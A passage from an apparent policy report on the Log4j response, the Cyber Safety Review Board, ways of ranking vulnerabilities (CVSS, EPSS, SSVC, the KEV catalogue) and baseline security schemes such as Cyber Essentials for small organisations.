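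China requires companies to report flaws in their own products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. Alibaba told the ministry about the Log4j flaw on 13 December, 19 days after telling Apache. News media reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba from an information-sharing partnership for the delay. The ministry did not explain the suspension to the Board, which could not verify the reason. The Board worried that such penalties would discourage researchers from reporting flaws to the people who could fix them, and that the two-day rule would let the Chinese government learn of flaws before other countries' defenders had a patch.

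### Four fixed versions in 18 days

The alerts of 10 December told organisations to install version 2.15.0. That advice was current for three days. Researchers who had begun to examine Log4j closely found that the repair was incomplete in certain unusual configurations. Version 2.16.0 was then recommended for four days, and version 2.17.0 for 11 days.

Apache also raised its severity rating for the second flaw after announcing it. Apache Software Foundation's *Apache Log4j CVEs* described the flaw as a way to make a program stop responding, and its first severity score was 3.7 out of 10. The foundation's later page, *Apache Log4j Security Vulnerabilities*, rates it critical, at 9.0, because in some configurations an attacker could run code. An administrator who read the first notice and decided that 2.15.0 was good enough until the new year made a reasonable decision based on wrong information.

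The remaining flaws were less urgent. Version 2.17.0 fixed another flaw that could make programs stop responding, with a severity score of 7.5, and 2.17.1 fixed one that attackers could exploit only if they could change Log4j's settings file. Once an organisation had 2.16.0 on the copies it knew about, its time was probably better spent looking for the copies it had missed. Advice to install the newest version everywhere instead sent staff back to copies they had already patched, and the Board reported "patching fatigue" among them.

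After each new version, suppliers also had to rebuild and test their products again, and advisers had to rewrite their notices. Security researchers at Cisco Talos (2021) published an advisory on 10 December, revised it the same day and on each of the next three days, and were still updating it on 21 December, by which time most of its content was newer than the first edition.

The Board collected a sample of official notices to show what defenders had to read. Apache and public bodies issued ten of them in the first six days, while security companies, software suppliers and newspapers were also publishing. Many of the people the Board interviewed had first heard of the flaw on Twitter. They valued the speed but soon wanted an authoritative source that they could take to their teams. Britain's NCSC had changed its procedures after serious flaws in Microsoft's email servers earlier that year.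 It tried to meet this need with instructions, separate advice for company boards and a live question-and-answer session.

### Shared lists of affected products

NCSC-NL normally updates its own advisory when it learns that another product is vulnerable. It expected too many updates for Log4j, so it put a list on GitHub and invited anyone to add to it. On 11 December, it acknowledged that the list was "by no means complete". NCSC-NL's *Log4j vulnerability* reported a "massive response" to the appeal for help, and the list's home page, *Log4shell vulnerabilities*, credits 273 contributors. NCSC-NL closed the list to changes on 16 June 2022.

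CISA opened a similar list on 13 December, with help from NCSC-NL and the security researcher Kevin Beaumont. A copy of the list includes a good entry for Apache Solr, a free search engine. It gives the affected versions (7.4.0 to 7.7.3 and 8.0.0 to 8.11.0), the version to install instead (8.11.1), a download link and the date of the information, 16 December. A technician who knew that the firm ran Solr could check the installed version against the entry and know whether to upgrade.

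The letting agency's manager has never heard of Solr and would need an entry under the camera company's name. Without one, the manager could not tell whether the product was safe or nobody had reported on it yet. The Dutch list reduced this uncertainty by including products known to be safe as well as vulnerable ones. Learning that a product is safe is as useful to a small firm as a warning, because the firm can stop searching.

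The lists depended on statements from suppliers, as the year 2000 clearing houses had. DevClass, a news site for software developers, described a "flood" of posts from tool makers and service providers explaining whether their users had to do anything. CISA vetted much of what it shared but told readers to check the rest for themselves. In the 1990s, Britain's Medical Devices Agency had refused to publish unverified claims about equipment. CISA's choice was better because attackers were already active, and a technician could start work from an incomplete list and correct it later.

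Small organisations benefited mainly when someone else read the lists for them. In *Which AV Products Are Easy Targets for the Log4j Vulnerability*, the trade magazine *CE Pro* pointed installers of audio-visual and home technology to both lists, noted that some of their suppliers were on them, and recommended further checks. ProVal Tech makes tools for IT providers, and according to its *plugin_proval_log4jsoftwarelist*, its scripts copied the Dutch list into a database table of suppliers, products, versions and status. An IT provider could use such a table to check the software of all its clients without the clients having to know that the list existed.

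Sector bodies mostly passed on official advice. NASCUS, the association of US state credit union supervisors, reproduced CISA's instructions in its *Apache Log4j Vulnerability Guidance*. The US health department (HHS) prepared a briefing for hospitals, *Log4j Vulnerabilities Health Sector*. Its timeline contains a small error, giving 5 December as the release date of the patched version, 2.15.0. Apache changed the code that day but did not release the version until 10 December.

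### A directive for agencies and a warning for companies

The emergency directive of 17 December applied only to federal civilian agencies. They had until 5 p.m. on 23 December to list every system that accepted data from the internet and to check the software on it against CISA's list, according to Industrial Cyber's *CISA releases emergency directive to mitigate threats caused by Log4j vulnerabilities*. By the same deadline they had to patch vulnerable products, protect them another way or take them off the network. Crowell & Moring's *CISA Emergency Directive Requires Immediate Mitigation of Log4j Vulnerabilities* (2021), a law firm's note to clients, adds that agencies had to report to CISA by 28 December.

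Jen Easterly, CISA's director, urged "every organization large and small" to follow the same steps. In a statement by CISA (2021), she said anyone running a vulnerable product should consider their "door wide open". Starting with internet-facing systems was good advice for organisations of any size, and a nine-person agency could have done it in an afternoon. The later steps assumed that an organisation had a software inventory and staff who could interpret the list. The joint advisory of 22 December ran to 11 pages and was also written for technical staff.

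The FTC (2022), which enforces US consumer protection law, warned on 4 January that it would use "its full legal authority" against companies that failed to take reasonable steps to protect consumers' data from Log4j or similar flaws. It cited the credit-reporting company Equifax, which agreed to pay $700 million to settle claims by federal and state authorities after a known but unpatched flaw exposed the personal information of 147 million people.

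The commission told companies to use CISA's guidance to check whether they had Log4j, update it to the most current version, make sure that their practices did not break the law, and pass the information to any subsidiaries whose customers might be at risk. It linked to Apache's download page instead of naming a version, so its advice did not go out of date. It did not explain what "reasonable steps" meant for a firm that could not find out whether it used Log4j. A sensible reading would be to ask suppliers, record their answers and install their updates, but a small firm had to work that out for itself.

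The warning seems to have had an effect. The Review Board cited anecdotal reports that it drove many companies to act, though these came from CISA, whose guidance the commission was promoting. The Board recommended that other regulators follow the commission's example. This approach combines CISA's technical knowledge, which regulators often lack, with the regulators' power to compel firms to act. It works only for firms that expect a regulator to notice them, and few very small firms do.

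### How the Review Board studied the response

President Biden called for the Cyber Safety Review Board in an executive order of May 2021, and Log4j was its first subject. Robert Silvers of the Department of Homeland Security chaired the 15-member Board, with Heather Adkins of Google as his deputy. It first met on 25 February 2022 and published its report on 11 July, after a 90-day review. Nearly 80 organisations and individuals voluntarily gave it information in interviews and in response to written requests.

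The Board found that most of the system had worked as intended. The Alibaba engineer had reported the flaw responsibly, Apache had taken it seriously, and governments and suppliers had published advice quickly, but organisations still struggled. Those that responded best knew where they used Log4j, had technical staff to spare, and had established ways of assessing a risk and getting the whole organisation to act. Israel's cyber agency credited its quick progress to having staff already assigned to critical infrastructure.

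Few organisations could do all this. Standard security frameworks had recommended asset inventories for years, and the year 2000 programmes had shown that many were inaccurate or missing. To find Log4j, an inventory had to list the components inside each program as well as the computers and programs themselves. The Board accepted that cataloguing software this way could be "prohibitively labor intensive" and that tools to do it automatically did not yet exist.

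One federal department reported spending 33,000 hours protecting its own networks, equal to 16 or 17 people working full time for a year at 2,000 hours each. Organisations told the Board that the work lasted weeks or months and delayed other important tasks, including fixing other flaws. The Board also heard of exhausted staff and feared that some would leave the profession.

When the Board reported, it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j. It also found that, "somewhat surprisingly", attackers had used the flaw less than many experts had predicted. Criminals had still used it to do harm. One security company had investigated several ransomware cases between January and March 2022, and others found hidden programs that used victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency.

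This outcome is hard to interpret for the same reason as the quiet first days of January 2000. The effort may have protected the most important systems before attackers reached them, or the flaw may have been harder to exploit profitably than its score implied. Both are plausible, since each product used Log4j in its own way and an attacker had to find out which text each one logged. Nobody knows how much harm the 33,000 hours prevented, so nobody can judge from that figure whether the advice was proportionate.

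### What voluntary evidence could not show

The main weakness of the Board's conclusions is that it could not compel evidence. Nine of the organisations it contacted did not respond or declined to, including Apple, Kaiser Foundation Hospitals, the network equipment maker Ubiquiti, VMware, and Sonatype, which runs the public library from which Java developers download Log4j. Palo Alto Networks was also among the nine, although one of its executives sat on the Board. VMware's answer would have been especially useful, because the security company Sophos had seen a wave of attacks on vulnerable VMware servers from 19 January 2022.

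The finding about attacks has the same limitation. Many victims did not record whether attackers got in through Log4j, and most had no duty to tell anyone. The Board acknowledged that there was no authoritative source on exploitation. US intelligence agencies told the Board that their analysis did not contradict its findings. This makes an undetected national disaster unlikely, but these agencies do not track break-ins at small businesses such as dental practices and letting agencies.

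The Board also had little evidence about small organisations. The firms on its list from outside the technology and telecoms industries were large ones, such as Boeing and Citigroup. It conceded that it had not reached all sectors, and said experience might differ with medical devices, home networking equipment and internet-connected gadgets, the last two of which small firms depend on heavily.

In a review of its first year, the Cyber Safety Review Board (2023) noted that it had borrowed its staff from CISA and relied on voluntary participation. It asked for a firmer structure, more resources and new authorities. Lawfare's *The First Cyber Safety Review Board Report is Out* had welcomed the Board as a counterpart to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes. The comparison was too favorable because crash investigators, unlike the Board, have a wreck to examine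 and can demand documents.

### Lists of ingredients for software

Several of the 19 recommendations concerned software bills of materials (SBOMs), which list the components in a program. If the camera company had shipped one that listed "Log4j 2.14.1", the letting agency's installer could have found the problem with a text search on 10 December and skipped the chain of phone calls.

The Board spoke to groups representing organisations that already had SBOMs, and none reported using one to find a vulnerable copy of Log4j. Suppliers described components in different ways, so a computer could not read the lists reliably. Some lists also left out version numbers, so an agency that saw only "Log4j" would know that it might have a problem, but not whether the supplier had already fixed it.

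The Board recommended that developers supply SBOMs anyway and improve them as the tools improved. It also urged the government to move towards buying only software that came with a basic SBOM. Biden signed executive order 14028, which included SBOM requirements, in May 2021, six months before Alibaba's engineer reported the flaw to Apache. Log4j can therefore at most have strengthened the case for those requirements, although ITPro's *A concerning number of Log4j downloads are still vulnerable four years on* credits it with prompting them. According to Sonatype's *Unnecessary Risk*, scrutiny after the flaw also included tighter European oversight through the NIS2 Directive and the Cyber Resilience Act.

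Even a perfect SBOM would be useless to most small firms if it arrived as a file with 400 component names. A firm's IT provider could help by using a tool that compares the file with published warnings and alerts the firm only when the firm needs to act.

### The recommendations and the Board by 2026

The remaining recommendations covered reporting of attacks, training for developers, funding for free software projects and help for the organisations that coordinate disclosure. The Board wanted CISA to move quickly on the reporting rules that Congress had approved in March 2022, which would require critical infrastructure operators to report serious incidents within 72 hours. These rules would fill part of the gap in the evidence, but not for small firms outside those sectors. The Board also wanted more staff for CERT/CC and a stronger CISA that could be the authoritative source defenders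 had lacked in December.

CISA has since shrunk. *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce* (Starks, 2026) reported that about 1,000 employees had left by September 2026, when House Democrats proposed a law requiring a full assessment of the agency's workforce. An agency with fewer people can still publish an alert within a day, but checking hundreds of suppliers' claims for a public list takes more staff.

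The Board later reviewed the 2023 break-in at Microsoft's Exchange Online email service, according to CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) Members*. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed all the Board's members. A short memo from the acting secretary of homeland security ended their memberships and those of several other advisory committees, citing "the misuse of resources". SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* reported that some observers had considered the Board one of CISA's few bright spots. Four Democratic senators asked the department to re-establish it that May, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity* (2025).

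Attacks by AI agents revived the idea of a review board in 2026. In September Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill for a five-member Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. The board could subpoena witnesses, which the Log4j review could not do, and would not assign legal fault. It would examine attacks by AI agents on federal systems or critical infrastructure, as well as near misses (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). A flaw like Log4j would therefore probably fall outside its scope unless AI agents exploited it. In November a bipartisan group proposed another review board for cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

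### Vulnerable copies still in circulation

The Board called Log4j an "endemic vulnerability" and expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer. Download figures support this. HEAL Security's *Over 40% of Log4j Downloads Are Vulnerable Versions of the Software* (2022) reported that 41% of the copies developers downloaded from the main Java library between 4 February and 10 March 2022 were older than the first fixed version. By 2025 the share had fallen to 13% of almost 300 million downloads, according to Sonatype's *Log4j in 2025* (2025). Sonatype later counted 42 million vulnerable downloads for the full year.

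The number of vulnerable downloads may have fallen much less than their share. Developers downloaded Log4j 28.6 million times in the three months before the flaw became public, or about 9.5 million times a month. If downloads continued at that rate in early 2022, the 41% that were vulnerable would be about 3.9 million a month. In 2025, vulnerable downloads averaged 3.5 million a month. Most of the fall in the share would then come from growth in downloads of safe versions, while old projects kept downloading vulnerable ones much as before.

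Nobody has a count of the vulnerable systems still running, and download figures are an unreliable estimate. They can overstate the risk, because an automated process may fetch the same old file every time it rebuilds a program, and researchers download vulnerable versions to test them. A vulnerable copy may also sit in a program that never logs text from outsiders. The figures also miss much of the equipment that small firms own, since a camera server that has run untouched since 2020 generates no downloads.

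Infosecurity Magazine's *Log4Shell Downloaded 40 Million Times in 2025* reports that vulnerable versions made up 29% of Log4j downloads in India, 28% in China and 22% in Japan, but 9% in the United States and 8% in France. Sonatype blames developers who choose a component once and never review it, and indirect dependencies, where a project includes Log4j only because another component does. Sonatype sells tools that address both problems, but its explanation fits what happened in December 2021. It also found that about 95% of all downloads of vulnerable components, not only Log4j, had a safer version available, so inattention was a bigger problem than a lack of patches.

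The problem extends well beyond Log4j. Datadog, which monitors its customers' software, found in its 2026 report *State of DevSecOps* that 59% of the Java services it examined had at least one known exploitable flaw. With so many flaws outstanding, advice to patch everything at once is no longer useful, and organisations need help deciding what to fix first.

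## Deciding which flaws to fix first, 2019 to 2025

Organisations cannot follow advice to patch everything at once, because flaws arrive faster than staff can fix them. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), a paper on predicting attacks, cites research at hundreds of companies, which on average fixed about 15.5% of their open flaws in a month. If such a company gains 100 new flaws a month, its backlog grows to about 645, the point at which 15.5% of the backlog equals 100. The company is then working as fast as it can and still has hundreds of open flaws, so its safety depends on which ones it fixes first.

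### The cost of following advice

In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argued that people who ignore security advice are making a reasonable trade, although many specialists thought them lazy or ignorant. Attacks harm a few people occasionally, while following the advice takes effort from everyone all the time. By his test, guidance is proportionate only if the effort of following it is less than the harm it can be expected to prevent.

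Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim spends 10 hours clearing up. The average loss is 6 minutes per user per year, or about one second a day. Advice that takes users longer than that to follow wastes more time than it saves, even if it prevents every attack.

Herley applied the test to phishing, in which criminals use fake websites to steal passwords. He put American losses at no more than $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each of 180 million adults online. At the minimum wage, that is worth less than three minutes of a user's time, and learning to spot a fake web address takes longer. He argued that specialists missed this because they described the worst case rather than the average harm users experienced. About 0.37% of users fell for phishing each year, so a victim's harm was about 270 times the average.

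Herley's arithmetic is sound, but it depends on loss figures that he admitted were scarce. If nobody knows how often weak passwords lead to theft, users' behaviour does not prove that they judged the risk correctly. Banks also refunded most of the losses he considered. An architects' practice that loses its clients' drawings has no guarantee of compensation, and the loss harms its clients too.

The test still works for a firm if the harm includes these losses. Suppose a flaw has a 1 in 500 chance of leading to a £4,000 loss this year. Fixing it is worth £8, which is too little to justify a £60 visit from an IT provider but more than enough to justify an automatic update. Advisers can therefore make advice worth following by making it cheaper to follow, as well as by choosing more serious risks.

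### Hundreds of instructions and no order

By 2017 there was more security advice than anyone could follow. Redmiles, Warford and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Quality Evaluation of Security and Privacy Advice on the Web*, asked 50 people to write searches for security advice and collected the top 20 Google results for each search. They added pages that security specialists and librarians recommended. The 1,264 documents on security and privacy contained 374 distinct instructions for ordinary users, such as "use unique passwords". The US government alone gave 205 of them.

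The researchers then measured quality in three ways, with 1,586 members of the public and 41 security professionals:

- **Comprehensibility.** Members of the public took tests of how well they understood the documents, including one in which readers fill in missing words.
- **Actionability.** Three people rated each instruction on how confident they were that they could carry it out, and on how time-consuming, disruptive and difficult it would be.
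- **Efficacy.** Three professionals judged whether a typical user who followed the instruction would be safer, no better off or worse off.

The public gave only 49 instructions the worst rating on any of the four measures of actionability, and the professionals judged 89% of all the instructions effective. But the general public's comprehension of the documents was low to partial.

The biggest weakness was the lack of priorities. Professionals placed 118 instructions among the top five things they would tell a user to do, and the public placed 146 among its top three. The two groups' priorities had little or no correlation. Some professionals were also out of date, as all three who rated "not change passwords unless they become compromised" called it harmful, although NIST had by then adopted it.

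The figure of 118 probably overstates the disagreement, because professionals rated instructions in batches of ten and none ranked the whole list. Even so, people can't use a list of 374 mostly useful instructions unless it is in order of priority. Redmiles and colleagues excluded advice for IT departments, so their results apply best to home users and small firms without one. They recommended that advisers measure which behaviours reduce break-ins and promote the smallest set that works.

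### One flaw under three ranking methods

Organisations can use three published methods to rank a backlog of flaws. The architects' remote-access program, which accepts any password longer than 200 characters, shows how the methods differ. Suppose it runs on an office server that anyone on the internet can reach, and an attacker who gets in can read, change and delete every file.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, an assessor answers eight questions about the flaw. Four concern how hard the attack is: whether it works over the internet, needs special conditions, needs an existing account, or needs a victim to do something such as click a link. Three concern the damage to the secrecy, accuracy and availability of data. The last is whether the damage spreads beyond the faulty component.

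Each answer has a fixed weight. The architects' flaw gets the worst answer to all four questions about difficulty and all three about damage, but the damage does not spread. The calculation is:

- ease of attack: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89
- damage: 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) = 5.87
- total: 9.76, which the method rounds up to 9.8, or "critical".

If the attacker could only read files, the damage part would fall to 3.60 and the score to 7.5. But the original 9.8 would not change if the server were disconnected from the internet or if no criminal knew about the flaw, because the published number is a "base score", which leaves out both facts. An organisation can adjust the score for its own circumstances, but small firms rarely have anyone to do so.

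EPSS, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw. Its statistical model learns from past flaws which features preceded attacks, such as the supplier's identity or the release of exploit code. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) described the first version, which predicted whether anyone would exploit a flaw within 12 months of the flaw's publication. Its developers chose 12 months partly because a study of almost 300 companies had found that they fixed 75% of flaws within 392 days. Later versions give the chance of an attack in the next 30 days and update it daily.

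The output is a percentage, which for the architects' flaw might start at 3% and rise to 70% once exploit code is public. The flaw and the numbers are invented, but the direction is realistic. The 70% would be the chance that someone tries to exploit the flaw somewhere, which is much higher than the chance that someone attacks this practice.

**SSVC**, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, replaces the score with a decision. CERT/CC published it in 2019, and CISA later adapted it. CERT/CC's version for organisations that install patches asks four questions:

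1. Is anyone exploiting the flaw, or is demonstration code public?
2. How exposed is the system to the internet?
3. Can an attacker automate the whole attack?
4. How badly would it affect people's safety and the organisation's essential work?

The architects' server is fully exposed, and a script could attack thousands like it. Nobody would be hurt, but the practice could not work without its files, which counts as a medium impact. The tree's answer therefore depends on the first question, about exploitation. It is "scheduled", meaning the next regular maintenance, if there is no exploit, "out-of-cycle", meaning sooner than that, if there is demonstration code, and "immediate" if attacks are under way.

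| Method | Output | Before any exploit exists | Once attacks begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS base score | Severity, 0 to 10 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| EPSS | Chance of attack within 30 days | 3% (invented) | 70% (invented) |
| SSVC | One of four actions | Scheduled | Immediate |

SSVC is the most useful of the three for a small firm, because it ends in an instruction and takes the firm's own exposure into account. It resembles the GAO's 1990s advice that agencies separate the systems they must fix from those that could wait. In 2026 Britain's NCSC named SSVC as a way to rank updates that an organisation cannot install automatically, according to Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*. But someone has to notice when the first answer changes. If the provider visits monthly, "scheduled" could leave this very easy attack open for weeks. A practice with one server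 should install the patch that evening, because it has no backlog to justify waiting.

### The catalogue of exploited flaws

CISA offered a simpler filter on 3 November 2021, when it opened its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the directive behind it, sets three conditions for listing a flaw:

1. It has a CVE number.
2. Reliable evidence shows that attackers have used it. Demonstration code is not enough.
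3. There is a clear remedy, such as a supplier's update.

CISA promises to add a flaw to its catalog within 24 hours of receiving evidence of exploitation. Its analysts leave out reports they do not fully trust. CISA removes an entry only if the supplier's update causes a bigger problem than the flaw, as Microsoft's faulty Meltdown update for Windows 7 arguably did in 2018.

The directive gave federal civilian agencies two weeks to fix most listed flaws, and six months for those numbered before 2021. From early 2022 CISA mostly set three-week deadlines. It granted no waivers, and agencies had to remove from the network anything they could not fix. But the directive required only reports and did not penalise agencies that missed a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. CISA (2021) strongly recommended the same priorities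 in its launch notice to private businesses and local governments, which it could not bind.

### One flaw in a hundred

Suppliers and researchers recorded more than 40,000 new flaws in 2025, and CISA added about 400 to its catalogue of known exploited flaws, equal to about 1% of that number, according to NCSC figures in Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*. SecurityWeek's *CISA KEV Catalog Expanded 20% in 2025, Topping 1,480 Entries* and UZCERT's *CISA KEV Catalog Expands* both report 245 additions, or about 0.6%. The NCSC's figure may include exploited flaws from other sources.

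Both percentages are approximate rates of exploitation, because each year's additions to the catalogue include old flaws. When the catalogue launched, CISA estimated that attackers had used fewer than 4% of all flaws on record. By any of these figures, most flaws never need an emergency response.

Suppose the products in a 40-person firm account for 500 of the year's 40,000 flaws, and each takes half an hour to fix by hand. Fixing them all would take 250 hours. If 1% of the 500 are in the catalogue, fixing those would take two and a half hours. In practice, one update often fixes dozens of flaws, and office computers can install it automatically overnight. The firm should leave automatic updates on for these computers and use the catalogue for equipment that someone has to update by hand, such as its router, its camera system or an old server.

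### Whether listed flaws get fixed faster

Ben Edwards of Bitsight, a company that rates organisations' security, studied the effect in *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (2024). Bitsight, which scans the whole internet, found at least one listed flaw in 35% of more than a million organisations during 2023. Half of the listed flaws it detected were gone within 174 days, compared with 621 days for other flaws.

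Severity explains part of that gap. Nearly 60% of the listed flaws in the sample were critical, compared with 30% of the others, and organisations fix critical flaws faster. Among flaws of equal severity, Edwards found that organisations fixed listed critical flaws 2.6 times as fast as unlisted ones, and listed high-severity flaws 1.8 times as fast. For medium flaws there was almost no difference. Attacks also lead to news coverage and warnings from suppliers, so the catalogue cannot explain all of the remaining gap.

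Comparing federal agencies with other organisations gives better evidence that binding orders work. Organisations overall fixed about 40% of listed flaws by CISA's deadline. Agencies fixed 63% more by the deadline than other organisations did, a difference of about 15 percentage points. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies fixed 53.6% on time and other organisations fixed 34.2%.

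CISA's own data support the same conclusion. When the catalogue passed 1,000 entries in 2023, CISA officials Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley reported in *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000* that the share of listed flaws left exposed for 45 days or more had fallen by 72% in federal agencies. It had fallen by 31% in state and local governments and critical infrastructure operators that used CISA's free scanning service. This second group had no legal duty to act, but had volunteered for regular scans, so it was probably more careful than most organisations. CISA was evaluating its own programme, and agencies also had dashboards that flagged listed flaws, so the order alone may not explain all of the difference.

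Edwards found that organisations with fewer employees took longer to fix listed flaws, probably because larger ones knew what they owned and had a plan. The study covered only systems visible from the internet and about a fifth of the catalogue, so it provides little evidence about office computers.

In 2025, more than 13,000 organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws, down from 38% a year earlier, according to CyberScoop's account of Verizon's annual breach report. The median time to fix one completely rose from 32 days to 43. Organisations also had more listed flaws to deal with, and many could not keep up even though the list covered only 1% of flaws. AI was probably not the cause, because the data predate the surge in flaw-finding with AI, as Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) pointed out.

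### What the catalogue and the scores miss

The catalogue can warn organisations only after attackers have found a victim. It also covers only publicly confirmed exploitation, so it may miss attacks on a few chosen targets, according to *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025), a paper on combining ranking methods. Goldstein and colleagues acknowledged that some attackers leave little trace and that suppliers may not track the first attacks on their own products.

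When CISA launched its list of exploited flaws, it reported that attackers were using 42% of such flaws on the day of disclosure, 50% within two days and 75% within 28 days. Attacks on at least half of them therefore begin before a two-week deadline expires. An organisation that waits for a flaw to be listed and then takes the full two weeks to fix it is relying on not being among the first targets.

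Small firms also can't assume that a product is safe because the catalogue doesn't list it. Edwards suspected that CISA leaves out flaws that are unlikely to affect federal agencies, and gave a flaw in the game Minecraft as an example. A till system that only corner shops use might be missing for the same reason. The catalogue also lists a flaw under the original product's name, so the letting agency with Log4j inside its camera software would have to ask the camera company for a patch.

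Severity scores can overstate or understate the risk a flaw poses. Many critical flaws are so complex that nobody has exploited them outside a laboratory. Attackers also combine lesser flaws, using one medium-rated flaw to get into a network and another to gain control of it. An organisation that fixes only critical flaws would still be exposed to these attacks. Scores can also change, as when Apache revised its score for the second Log4j flaw.

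The catalogue also does not rank its entries. Goldstein and colleagues compared a listed flaw in a public web server that handles customer accounts with the same flaw in an internal system that shows the cafeteria menu. The web server flaw is far more urgent. CISA's June 2026 directive, which replaced the 2021 one, takes such differences into account. It sets deadlines of 3 to 60 days, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*.

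The deadline now depends on whether the system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether an attacker can automate the exploit, and how much control a successful attack gives. The first three factors closely match questions in CERT/CC's decision tree. Agencies no longer have to rank flaws by CVSS, and when they patch the most serious ones they must check whether an intruder is already inside, since a patch rarely removes one, as Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* explained.

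### The numbering system beneath them all

All these methods depend on the CVE list, which MITRE has run since 1999. CVSS scores and EPSS predictions are published by CVE number, and CISA cannot add a flaw to its catalogue that has no CVE number.

In a letter that became public on 15 April 2025, MITRE warned the CVE programme's board that the government contract to run the list of software flaws would expire the next day. CISA extended the contract on 16 April for 11 months. Members of the board announced a separate foundation to reduce the programme's dependence on one government, and the European Union opened its own database of flaws in May. The new contract reported in 2026 removed the immediate risk, but the United States government still pays for the programme, which is used worldwide.

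The existing records would have survived a lapse, but a supplier, a scanning company and a response team could each have given the same new flaw a different name. An organisation might then have patched one flaw twice or overlooked it. Delays in numbering already cause smaller problems. Goldstein and colleagues described racing to get numbers for flaws that attackers were exploiting before a patch existed, because a missing number could slow down every defender.

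## Basic security schemes for small organisations, 2014 to 2026

Ranking security flaws helps only organisations that have someone to read the ranking. Most small firms don't, so several governments offer them a short list of protective measures, called controls, to put in place before any particular flaw appears. The UK government launched its scheme, Cyber Essentials, in June 2014 with five controls. The scheme is unusually well documented because the government later paid for an evaluation and publishes the number of certificates every quarter. In the year to June 2026, at most about half of large employers and at most 1.4% of firms with one to nine employees held a certificate.

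### Five controls in one small office

The five controls appear in Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024). In the architects' practice, where the remote-access program accepts any password longer than 200 characters, they would work roughly as follows:

1. Firewalls let the internet reach only secure and necessary services. The practice has to decide whether staff need remote access, and block it if they do not.
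2. Secure configuration means that computers run only what they need. The IT provider removes an old file-sharing program that nobody uses.
3. User access control gives accounts only to authorised people, and only for what their jobs require. An attacker who gets in as a junior architect cannot open the payroll files.
4. Malware protection stops known harmful programs from running, including those that an intruder tries to install.
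5. Security update management keeps software patched. The practice has 14 days from release to install fixes for high-risk and critical flaws.

The practice can take all of these steps without knowing about the password flaw. If nobody works from home, the first control removes the danger before the flaw is public. Otherwise the practice depends mainly on the fifth control, and its 14-day limit may be too long. CISA found in 2021 that attackers were using half of all exploited flaws within two days of disclosure. Automatic updates shorten the wait, so the limit matters most for equipment that someone has to update by hand.

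Cyber Essentials targets common attacks that use widely available tools. The UK government's *Cyber Essentials Scheme* (2025), a note for public buyers, warns that the scheme does not address advanced, targeted attacks.

### Getting the certificate

To get a Cyber Essentials certificate, a firm completes an online questionnaire, a board member or director signs it, and an assessor checks the answers. Cyber Essentials Plus covers the same controls, but the assessor also tests a sample of the firm's devices. Both certificates last 12 months. IASME, the company that has run the scheme for the government since 2020, licenses more than 340 certification bodies to do the assessments.

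The basic Cyber Essentials fee runs from £320 to £600 plus VAT, depending on the number of employees, according to IASME's *The Benefits of Certification*. The fee includes cyber insurance for UK organisations with a turnover under £20 million that certify the whole organisation. Cyber Essentials Plus costs much more. Forensic Control (2026), a certification company, charges £1,350 a year for up to nine users and £1,600 for 10 to 49.

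The rules became stricter for applications started after 26 April 2026. A firm now fails automatically if it misses the 14-day limit, or if it does not use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone) on every cloud service that offers it, even if the supplier charges extra (IASME's *Important Update* (2026)). The NCSC wants higher baselines partly because it expects advanced AI models to make flaws faster and cheaper to exploit, according to the *NCRCG 2026 Q2 Report* (2026) by CyberSmart, which sells certification. Many firms would have to change their habits to pass. In late 2025, DSIT found that 34% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within 14 days, and 47% required a second proof of identity for any network or application.

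Central government and NHS bodies ask for the certificate only in certain contracts. The procurement note covers suppliers that handle personal information about citizens or government staff, and those that run IT systems for official data. One example is car hire for civil servants, because the hire company holds their home addresses and licence numbers. The note exempts a self-employed driving instructor with ten pupils and little personal data. Buyers "must not take a blanket approach", and have to accept equivalent controls from a supplier without a certificate.

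The requirement has since spread. Criminal legal aid firms have needed a certificate since October 2025, and suppliers on the latest version of G-Cloud, the government's catalogue of cloud services, also need one, according to Cybertec Security's *G-Cloud 15 Suppliers Take Note*, another seller's page. Defence suppliers have a separate scheme. A Ministry of Defence director has said that any higher levels of certification for lower-tier suppliers should be due after 31 December 2026 (Defence Digital's *One year of Defence Cyber Certification* (2026)), which gives subcontractors more time.

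### The American and Australian lists

CISA published its Cross-Sector Cybersecurity Performance Goals in October 2022. They are free, voluntary practices for operators of critical infrastructure, such as hospitals and water utilities, and do not lead to a certificate. According to the FAQ page *Cybersecurity Performance Goals*, CISA intends them to help organisations spend their security budgets where they have most effect.

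Because there were no certificates to count, CISA estimated adoption using its free scanning service, which checks an organisation's internet-facing systems for flaws. From the scan data, it inferred whether 7,791 participants were meeting six of the goals between August 2022 and August 2024 (CISA's *Cybersecurity Performance Goals Adoption Report*). An outside scan can detect an unpatched web server, but not whether staff have had training or backups have been tested.

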